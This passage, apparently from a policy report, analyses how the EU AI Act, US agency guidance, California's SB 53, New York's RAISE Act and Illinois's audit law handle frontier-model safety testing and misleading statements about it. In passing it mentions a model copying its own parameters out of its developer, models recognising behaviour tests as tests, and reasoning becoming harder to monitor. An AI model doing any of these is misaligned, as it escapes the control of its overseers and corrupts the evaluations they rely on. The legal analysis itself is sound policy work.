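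The European Commission suggests that non-signatories carry out a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with the Code's. A company that refused to sign and gives its testers five days with a model would have to explain why five days are enough when the Code's example is 20 business days. It would then be judged against the Code despite having rejected it. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that "forcing" is too strong a word, but the extra requests are a disadvantage of not signing.

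### Guidelines that bind their author

The Commission's guidelines do not bind AI companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission itself is less free to ignore the guidelines, because the court also held in *Dansk Rørindustri*, the cartel case about foreseeable fines, that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines. If it departs from them without good reason, it may breach principles such as equal treatment.

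The guidelines on counting training computation show the difference. They let a provider report an estimate that it believes is accurate to within 30%. Suppose a company estimates in good faith that it used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold, but the true figure is 1.1 × 10²⁵. The error is about 22% of the estimate, so the Commission would struggle to justify a fine for not reporting the model earlier. But a court deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold would not have to allow any margin, because the Act contains none.

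Guidelines can also widen a duty. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The European Commission reads the reporting duty to include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and a model copying its own parameters out of the company. This difference helps explain why lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The Commission's reading is sensible, but a court might find that it goes beyond the Act's definition.

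A company that disagrees usually cannot sue over the guidelines themselves. In *Fédération bancaire française*, a 2021 case about guidelines for banks, the Court of Justice held that nobody can bring a direct action to annul non-binding guidelines, although a national court can ask it whether they are valid. An AI company will normally have to wait for the Commission to take a decision against it, then challenge that decision.

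The Commission can also use guidelines to update the Code. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, but each signatory decides whether to sign an updated version, according to the European Commission. A much stricter version could lose signatories. But under recital (i) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories agree to read the safety chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The office could advise, for instance, that rigorous testing includes reporting a statistical interval with every success rate. Signatories would then have to read the Code that way without signing anything new.

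The AI Office prefers even less formal methods. It starts with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and uses its formal powers only if those fail, according to the European Commission. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the office, to help apply the Code consistently. Engineers can use these channels to settle test details that would take years to put into a standard. But the public and companies outside these discussions may not learn what the office has accepted.

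### When American guidance binds in practice

US federal agencies must invite comments on a new rule, but normally not on policy statements or explanations of an existing rule. Agencies are therefore tempted to put new requirements in their guidance. The leading case on that practice concerned the testing of factory emissions.

A 1992 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule required a factory's operating permit to include regular monitoring if the relevant emission standard contained none. In 1998 two EPA officials issued a 19-page guidance document that went further, directing state authorities to review the tests that standards already required and add more where those seemed insufficient. Companies complained that states were now insisting on continuous electronic monitoring of smoke, although the standard called for a trained observer to look at the plume.

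In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the EPA argued that its guidance was not binding and pointed to a closing paragraph that described it as "intended solely as guidance". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the argument. Judge Randolph called that paragraph boilerplate and wrote of the rest, "It commands, it requires, it orders, it dictates." The court held that guidance binds in practice if the agency treats it like a rule in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies or states to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply. It set the guidance aside because the EPA had in effect amended its rule without inviting comments.

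The judges also rejected the idea that a test method is a mere technicality. A new way of measuring emissions can make the limit itself stricter, and testing costs money. The companies said one smokestack test costs tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 a test, moving from yearly to monthly tests would raise the annual cost to $360,000.

People who want stricter rules can use the same doctrine. In a case brought by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, the D.C. Circuit (2011) struck down another EPA guidance document, holding that it was in effect a binding rule and that part of it violated the Clean Air Act. So an agency that relaxed an AI testing rule through guidance could also lose in court.

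American agencies can recommend the details of a test in guidance, but they must be willing to approve other methods. Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act and the Under Secretary publishes guidance recommending 59 attempts at a simulated network attack. The guidance would probably survive a legal challenge if officials accepted 30 attempts from a private verifier with good reasons. But if they refused a licence to every verifier that proposed fewer than 59, a verifier could have the guidance set aside.

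The non-binding status of the European guidelines would look doubtful under this approach. The European Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, which is one of the signs the American court treated as evidence of a binding rule.

After *Appalachian Power*, the Supreme Court made guidance easier to change. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), it held that an agency can reverse its interpretation of a rule without inviting comments, even if the old interpretation was long established. An agency can therefore withdraw guidance that companies rely on as quickly as it issued it.

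### Fifteen years of guidance for bank models

Banks use statistical models to predict, for example, which borrowers will default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk of relying on a faulty model. It advised banks to have people independent of a model's developers check the model's design, watch how it performed and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 200 should default, and 300 defaults would be a strong sign of a problem with the model.

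Banks and their suppliers relied heavily on this guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reported that the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, wanted supervisors to repeal the guidance, while senior model-risk executives at US banks wanted to keep consistent supervision. The executives may have had a practical motive, since it is easier to justify a testing budget when a supervisor expects the testing.

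On 17 April 2026 the supervisors withdrew the guidance and replaced it with a weaker version, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises. The new text still covers testing, validation and comparison with outcomes, but it sets no enforceable standards, and the supervisors promise not to criticise a bank for ignoring it. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the supervisors call "novel and rapidly evolving" and planned to ask the public for information about. The Federal Reserve notes that supervisors may still act on violations of law.

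An opinion piece in American Banker complained that this left banks to sort out AI agents for themselves. A blog post from FINOS, a group that promotes open-source software in finance, advised banks to stop citing the 2011 guidance as the reason to validate a generative AI system. It said such systems still need validation, which banks should now justify by citing consumer-protection law, rules on suppliers and their own boards' commitments.

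This record weakens the usual case for guidance, which is that agencies can keep it current. The 2011 text stayed in place for 15 years, through most of the rise of modern machine learning, and the same bulletin withdrew 1997 advice on credit scoring. Supervisors could have revised either document at any time, but when they did, they removed the expectations for the newest systems instead of updating them. A statute would have been harder to weaken, although it might also have kept banks using 2011 testing methods.

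### What NIST and CAISI have published

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, gives general advice to any organisation that builds or uses AI. Its AI 800 series deals more directly with advanced models and now comes from CAISI, a NIST unit with no power to order tests.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) appeared as a draft in July 2024. A revised draft followed in January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, and added appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Like California's Working Group, AI 800-1 focuses on the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology.

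A second draft document, AI 800-2, followed in January 2026 and covers automated benchmarks. It advises testers to choose a benchmark that fits their purpose, record how they ran it, report statistical uncertainty and claim no more than the results support. A developer that followed this advice could claim little from a biology quiz. But the draft has little guidance on human uplift studies or red-teaming, which may matter more for the catastrophic risks covered by the state laws.

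AI 800-3, a February 2026 technical report on the statistics of testing, distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its likely score on similar new ones. Suppose a tester asks 50 questions ten times each and the model gets half of the 500 answers right. If each answer were independent evidence, the 95% margin would be about 4 points either way. But if the model always gets some questions right and the others wrong, the repeats add no information about new questions, and the margin is about 14 points. A developer that reported the 4-point margin could claim to be safely below a threshold that falls within the 14-point margin.

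The EU Code's criteria for rigour lack this kind of detail, and a statute could hardly contain it. But the advice is easy to ignore because nobody has to follow the AI 800 documents, and CAISI, which writes them, depends on the priorities of whoever runs the Commerce Department. In June 2025, when CAISI got its present name, the department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

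State law gives these documents some indirect force, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act hold large developers to what their frameworks promise about national standards. If a developer writes "we report uncertainty as AI 800-2 recommends", the nonbinding advice becomes a promise that the attorney general can enforce, whereas "NIST's work informs our methods" promises almost nothing. A careful company would also name the edition, since a new version could otherwise change what it had promised.

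### Rewarding developers that follow guidance

A legislature can encourage companies to follow guidance without making it compulsory, by giving a legal advantage to those that do. Ohio did this for data security in 2018. A company that suffers a data breach has a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's on cybersecurity. When NIST revises the framework, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

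Texas has applied the idea to AI in a law in force since January 2026. A company can avoid liability for a breach if it discovers the breach through its own internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The law therefore rewards companies for looking for problems as well as for having the right documents.

Giving a legal advantage to AI developers who use a recommended test would give them more legal certainty, but it could also discourage them from switching to better tests. Suppose a developer using the recommended test faces no risk of a penalty, while one using a better test faces a 5% chance that a regulator will misjudge it and fine the company $20 million. The better test then costs an extra $1 million on average, even if it is no more expensive to run. Most developers would choose the recommended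 test, even after researchers had shown that it missed dangerous abilities.

A drafter could reduce this risk with a clause like the following, which is invented:

> (1) A court shall presume that a developer tested a model adequately for a risk if it used the method in CAISI's current guidance on that risk, or another method that drew out at least as much dangerous ability from the same model. (2) The presumption does not apply if the developer knew or should have known that its method understated the model's ability. (3) Guidance supports the presumption for 12 months after CAISI publishes or renews it.

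The alternative in paragraph (1) works because elicitation methods can be compared by how much capability they bring out. If the recommended method produces 6 successes in 60 attempts and the developer's own produces 18, the developer's method has found more. The comparison requires running both methods enough times to rule out luck, so a regulator might accept one comparison for several similar models. The alternative would not work for tests of behaviour, where a higher score may reflect a test that models can more easily recognise as a test.

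The expiry date in paragraph (3) means CAISI has to revisit its guidance. If it does nothing, developers lose the presumption but still have a duty to test. The bank supervisors' decision shows why the duty should outlast the guidance. If a statute had defined a bank's testing duty solely by the 2011 guidance, withdrawing that guidance would have left banks with no duty to test generative AI.

The clause could slow changes to CAISI's guidance. Once a presumption depends on the guidance, the guidance has legal consequences, and companies could argue under *Appalachian Power* that CAISI must invite comments before changing it. Congress could avoid the argument by setting a short comment period, perhaps 30 days, with an exception for methods that have stopped working.

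Even then, CAISI could weaken the testing duty without a vote in Congress by recommending an easy test. The EU reduces this risk by reserving the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, which go through votes and a Commission check. The European Commission describes codes of practice as temporary tools until such standards exist. The AI Office can therefore expect more than the Code as research advances, but signatories get less certainty than they would from a presumption.

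## Is a developer liable for testing badly, or only for misdescribing its tests?

California and New York can penalise a large developer for describing its tests falsely or breaking its own promises about them, but not for poor testing as such. The EU can penalise poor testing itself. Illinois will require an outside auditor to check whether a developer followed its plan.

### What the state laws penalise

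SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Large developers also may not make one about how they carry out or comply with their frameworks. The ban covers interviews and blog posts as well as the documents the law requires. Exaggerating a model's coding score would not break it, because the statement must concern catastrophic risk or the framework.

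The ban exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a developer reports that its model never completed a simulated attack, then discovers that a broken tool had stopped every attempt. If its engineers had checked the tools in the usual way, the exemption would probably apply. If nobody had read any records of the runs, the developer might still have acted in good faith, but the attorney general could argue that the statement was not reasonable. A court can therefore consider the quality of the testing, but only when the statement about it is false or misleading.

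Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists what can bring a penalty:

- failing to publish or send a compliant document;
- making a false or misleading statement;
- failing to report an incident;
- failing to comply with the developer's own framework.

The penalty depends on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The section does not include a rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether the same false sentence in a report, a blog post and an interview would count as one violation or three.

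These penalties apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million that lied about catastrophic risk would break the ban but face no penalty under this section. The attorney general might instead try the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

New York's amended RAISE Act copies the ban and its exemption. The original act prohibited only "knowingly" false or materially misleading statements and omissions, and only in documents produced under the act, according to the National Law Review. The amended version therefore covers statements in more places, and some careless statements as well as deliberate ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

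New York's act bars private lawsuits over violations, according to the State Senate's text. California's law has no such express bar, and it lets employees who work on these risks sue over retaliation, Wilson Sonsini notes. New York's DIGIT office can impose some penalties itself, after a hearing. A large developer that operates without a current disclosure statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes.

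### What securities law can teach

Courts have had little chance to interpret these new clauses, but American securities law has dealt with misleading statements to investors since the 1930s. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of available information. SB 53 does not specify whose view determines whether a fact is material. An investor might not care about a worrying biological test result that never delays a product, so it would make more sense for a court to ask what would matter to someone judging catastrophic risk.

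A statement can mislead without containing anything false. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court compared pure silence to a child who does not tell his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to one who says only that he had dessert. Under the main rule against securities fraud, investors can sue over the half-truth but not the silence. For example, "The model completed none of 60 simulated attacks" would be a half-truth if the model had refused to start 55 of them. SB 53 is stricter about silence in one respect, because the attorney general can penalise a large developer that leaves a required item out of its report.

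Courts usually dismiss claims over puffery, meaning statements too general for anyone to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a health insurer's broad statements about its commitment to compliance were puffery. A court would probably treat "We are committed to rigorous safety testing" the same way. But in *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014), the same appeals court let a case proceed against a solar panel maker that had described its pollution equipment and round-the-clock monitoring teams without revealing that they were failing to prevent serious pollution. A developer that describes its testing in detail takes on a similar risk if it knows that the tests did not work.

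Most conclusions about a model's safety are opinions, and the leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it was reached, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, an investor would assume that a company had consulted a lawyer before saying it believed its conduct was lawful.

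"We believe the model gives no significant help with biological weapons" is the same kind of statement. A reader would assume the developer had tested this seriously. If it had only run a multiple-choice quiz and did not say so, the statement could be misleading even if everyone at the company believed it. If the developer disclosed the quiz, the reader could discount the conclusion, and the developer would probably not be liable. Under this approach, weak testing creates legal risk only when a developer claims more than its tests can support.

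SB 53's enforcement is much weaker than that of securities law. Investors who lose money after a misleading statement can sue for their losses, which can reach hundreds of millions of dollars at a large company. People harmed by a dangerous model cannot recover anything through SB 53's penalties. A developer that sells shares is also subject to securities law, so a false safety claim could violate both laws.

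### What the EU can do about a bad test

The AI Office can examine the testing itself because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation. The AI Act gives the European Commission several powers over general-purpose models:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
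- Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a provider that broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". A developer could therefore be fined for a careless test even if it reported the test honestly. It could also be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request, or for refusing access for an evaluation. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models contain no general ban on misleading the public about risk like the one in the American laws.

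As adopted in 2024, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask providers to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation and legal representatives. It does not mention Article 55, which requires model evaluation, so the Commission cannot use that power to ask for a better test. It can ask for safeguards only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The threat of a fine may still be enough to get a provider to improve its test.

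### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mondaq may have used the date of the announcement, since Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen posted about enforcement on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, is more likely to know when the requests arrived.

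One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq says the copyright set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the Office's informal dialogues. Other accounts apply the figure of 30 to both subjects together, so it is unclear how many developers had to answer questions about testing. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

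Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October and that some of the companies were Chinese. According to Uuk, the Commission's further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission had announced no fine, formal evaluation or finding that a developer's testing broke the Act.

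Three months is a short time for this kind of investigation. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the AI Act.

### The auditor in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, combines the other states' disclosure duties with a yearly independent audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend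 on the result.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has met the requirements for its framework and assesses its internal controls. The report must describe any material departures from the requirements and explain the auditor's methods, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Under the Senate's version of the bill, a developer that fails to have an audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure and $3 million for later ones.

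The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. An auditor could discover that a developer skipped a test or reported the wrong score, but would still judge the choice of test largely against the developer's own plan. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Such standards cover how to conduct an audit and don't specify how many attempts a cyberattack test needs.

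The auditor must be able to draw on technical experts in the safety of frontier models, who would recognise a weak test. But the Senate version calls for recommendations only on how the developer could better ensure compliance with the Act, so an expert who thought a quiz was inadequate might have no obvious place to say so. The clause would be stronger if it required the auditor to state whether the tests could support the developer's conclusions. The auditor would not have to set a pass mark or choose a better test.

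The Senate version also limits the auditor's access. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted documents, but has no express right to run the model. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor could still count the successful runs in the records, but would find it hard to check whether better tools would have produced more successes.

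The audits may help other states. A developer will probably use much the same framework everywhere, so if an Illinois audit report describes a departure from it, California's attorney general could have the evidence to sue.

### Four developers under each law

Suppose four large developers each release a model that can sometimes take over a simulated company network.

- Developer A runs 60 attempts on a version that does not refuse and reports six successes.
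- Developer B promises a 100-question quiz on network security in its framework. It runs the quiz, reports the score and makes clear that a quiz cannot rule out real hacking ability.
- Developer C runs the same test as A, with the same six successes, but reports none.
- Developer D writes only that it "evaluates cyber risk by methods it considers appropriate". It runs no test and reports that it has considered the risk.

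| Developer | California and New York | Illinois, from 2028 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: good test, truthfully reported | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty for the testing |
| B: weak test, truthfully reported | No penalty | No penalty | Possible fine, since a quiz is unlikely to be state of the art |
| C: good test, misreported | Up to $1 million; up to $3 million for a repeat in New York | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Possible fine if it gives the AI Office the false figure |
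| D: no test, vague framework | Unclear | Unclear | Possible fine for not evaluating the model |

Developer B goes unpunished in all three states. An Illinois auditor could truthfully report that it had followed its framework.

Developer D's liability depends on how a court reads its framework. The attorney general could argue that the framework describes no thresholds for dangerous abilities and so does not comply. That argument is strongest in New York, where the description must be "in detail". D's statement that it had considered the risk might also be misleading under the reasoning in Omnicare, if readers would assume that D had tested for it. If D had written that it ran no tests, only the dispute over the framework would remain.

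Anyone can see what is wrong with B's quiz, but the state laws allow it. Developer C is the hardest to catch, because a false score looks the same to an outsider as a true one. Repeating the test on the public model might not help, since that version may refuse to attack anything. An employee would have to come forward, or an auditor or investigator would have to read the records. Whistleblower protection and audits therefore do more to enforce the ban on false statements than publication alone.

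### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, Fortune reported. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it was treating as having "high" cyber capability. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour at that level, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

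The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release is publicly known. Its later investigation of the Hugging Face break-in also has no known outcome.

The dispute concerned what OpenAI had promised, and the Midas Project could raise it because OpenAI had published both its framework and its reasons for not applying the safeguards. A company with a one-paragraph framework would have been much harder to accuse. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear promise. American courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and legislators could adopt a similar rule for frameworks, such as requiring courts to read a promise as a reasonable member of the public would have read it on the day it was published.

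### Does the law reward vague promises?

A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies "an incentive" to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The incentive is real, but the maximum penalty limits its size. Suppose a developer promises a human uplift study before each of four releases a year, and each time there is a 5% chance that it releases the model before finishing the study. It would break its promise once every five years on average, so with a maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty would be at most $200,000 a year. A vaguer promise would eliminate that expected penalty. Bad publicity and legal fees would probably cost more than the penalty.

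Raising the penalty would discourage lying, but it would not solve the problem because it would also make a vague framework more attractive. With the $10 million maximum from the earlier draft, the same promise would cost up to $2 million a year on average. Large EU fines give providers less reason to be vague, because a provider must test its model whether or not it has promised to.

A company's honest statements can also lead to demands that it stop a release. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported Virkkunen's view that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. Her position is reasonable, but it gives companies another reason to describe bad results mildly.

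Evidence from actual frameworks is limited. Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, because it wanted to avoid slowing down. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and then broken it, California could have sued. The new version also introduced regular risk reports, which made it more informative even though it was less binding about pausing. One revision isn't enough to establish that SB 53 makes companies vaguer, especially when competition explains this change better. But it does show that a company can legally withdraw a promise before breaking it.

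Supporters of disclosure reply that the public can judge weak testing even if a court cannot punish it. With GPT-6 Astra, for example, Martino Lena could criticise OpenAI's treatment of refusals because the company had described it. OpenAI also disclosed in the same document that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, and released the model anyway. SB 53 does not penalise a company for admitting this, so critics learn more than they would under a law that treated every admitted weakness as a violation.

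The public can judge a company's tests only if the company publishes enough detail. Readers of B's report can see that it ran a quiz, but readers of D's report learn almost nothing. Requiring companies to publish specific facts about each test, such as the number of attempts, the tools and whether the model could refuse, would do more to prevent vague reports than a larger penalty for false ones.

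### Who could judge an evaluation?

A regulator needs specialists to decide whether a test was good enough. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. In September, the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, it depends more on the companies' own evidence. Signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, complained that the strictest duties rest on providers' own declarations, according to Uuk. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results.

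An office could probably review every report without hundreds of staff, though a serious dispute could take months. In an invented example, if 15 companies each released three models a year, and each model needed a review for each of the Code's four named risks, there would be 180 reviews. At two weeks each, that is 360 weeks of work, or about eight full-time specialists.

The computing needed to repeat the tests may be affordable, but the work would take more engineers. Sixty attempts at a simulated attack, with up to 100 million tokens each, would use up to 6 billion tokens and cost up to $12,000 at an assumed average price of $2 per million. Building a realistic network and giving the model tools as good as an attacker's would be harder.

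New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, so their offices can hire experts without relying entirely on the general budget. California's SB 53 has no such charge and gives no state office the job of judging test quality. The state's attorney general would have to hire outside experts for a case, but would need fewer of them to check whether a company did what it promised than to judge whether the promise was adequate.

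Expertise is also not enough without legal power. The UK's AI Security Institute has more published experience with cyber evaluations than most regulators, but it depends on companies for access. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The AI Office could demand access to a model on the EU market and fine a company that refused, but it would still need people able to run the test.
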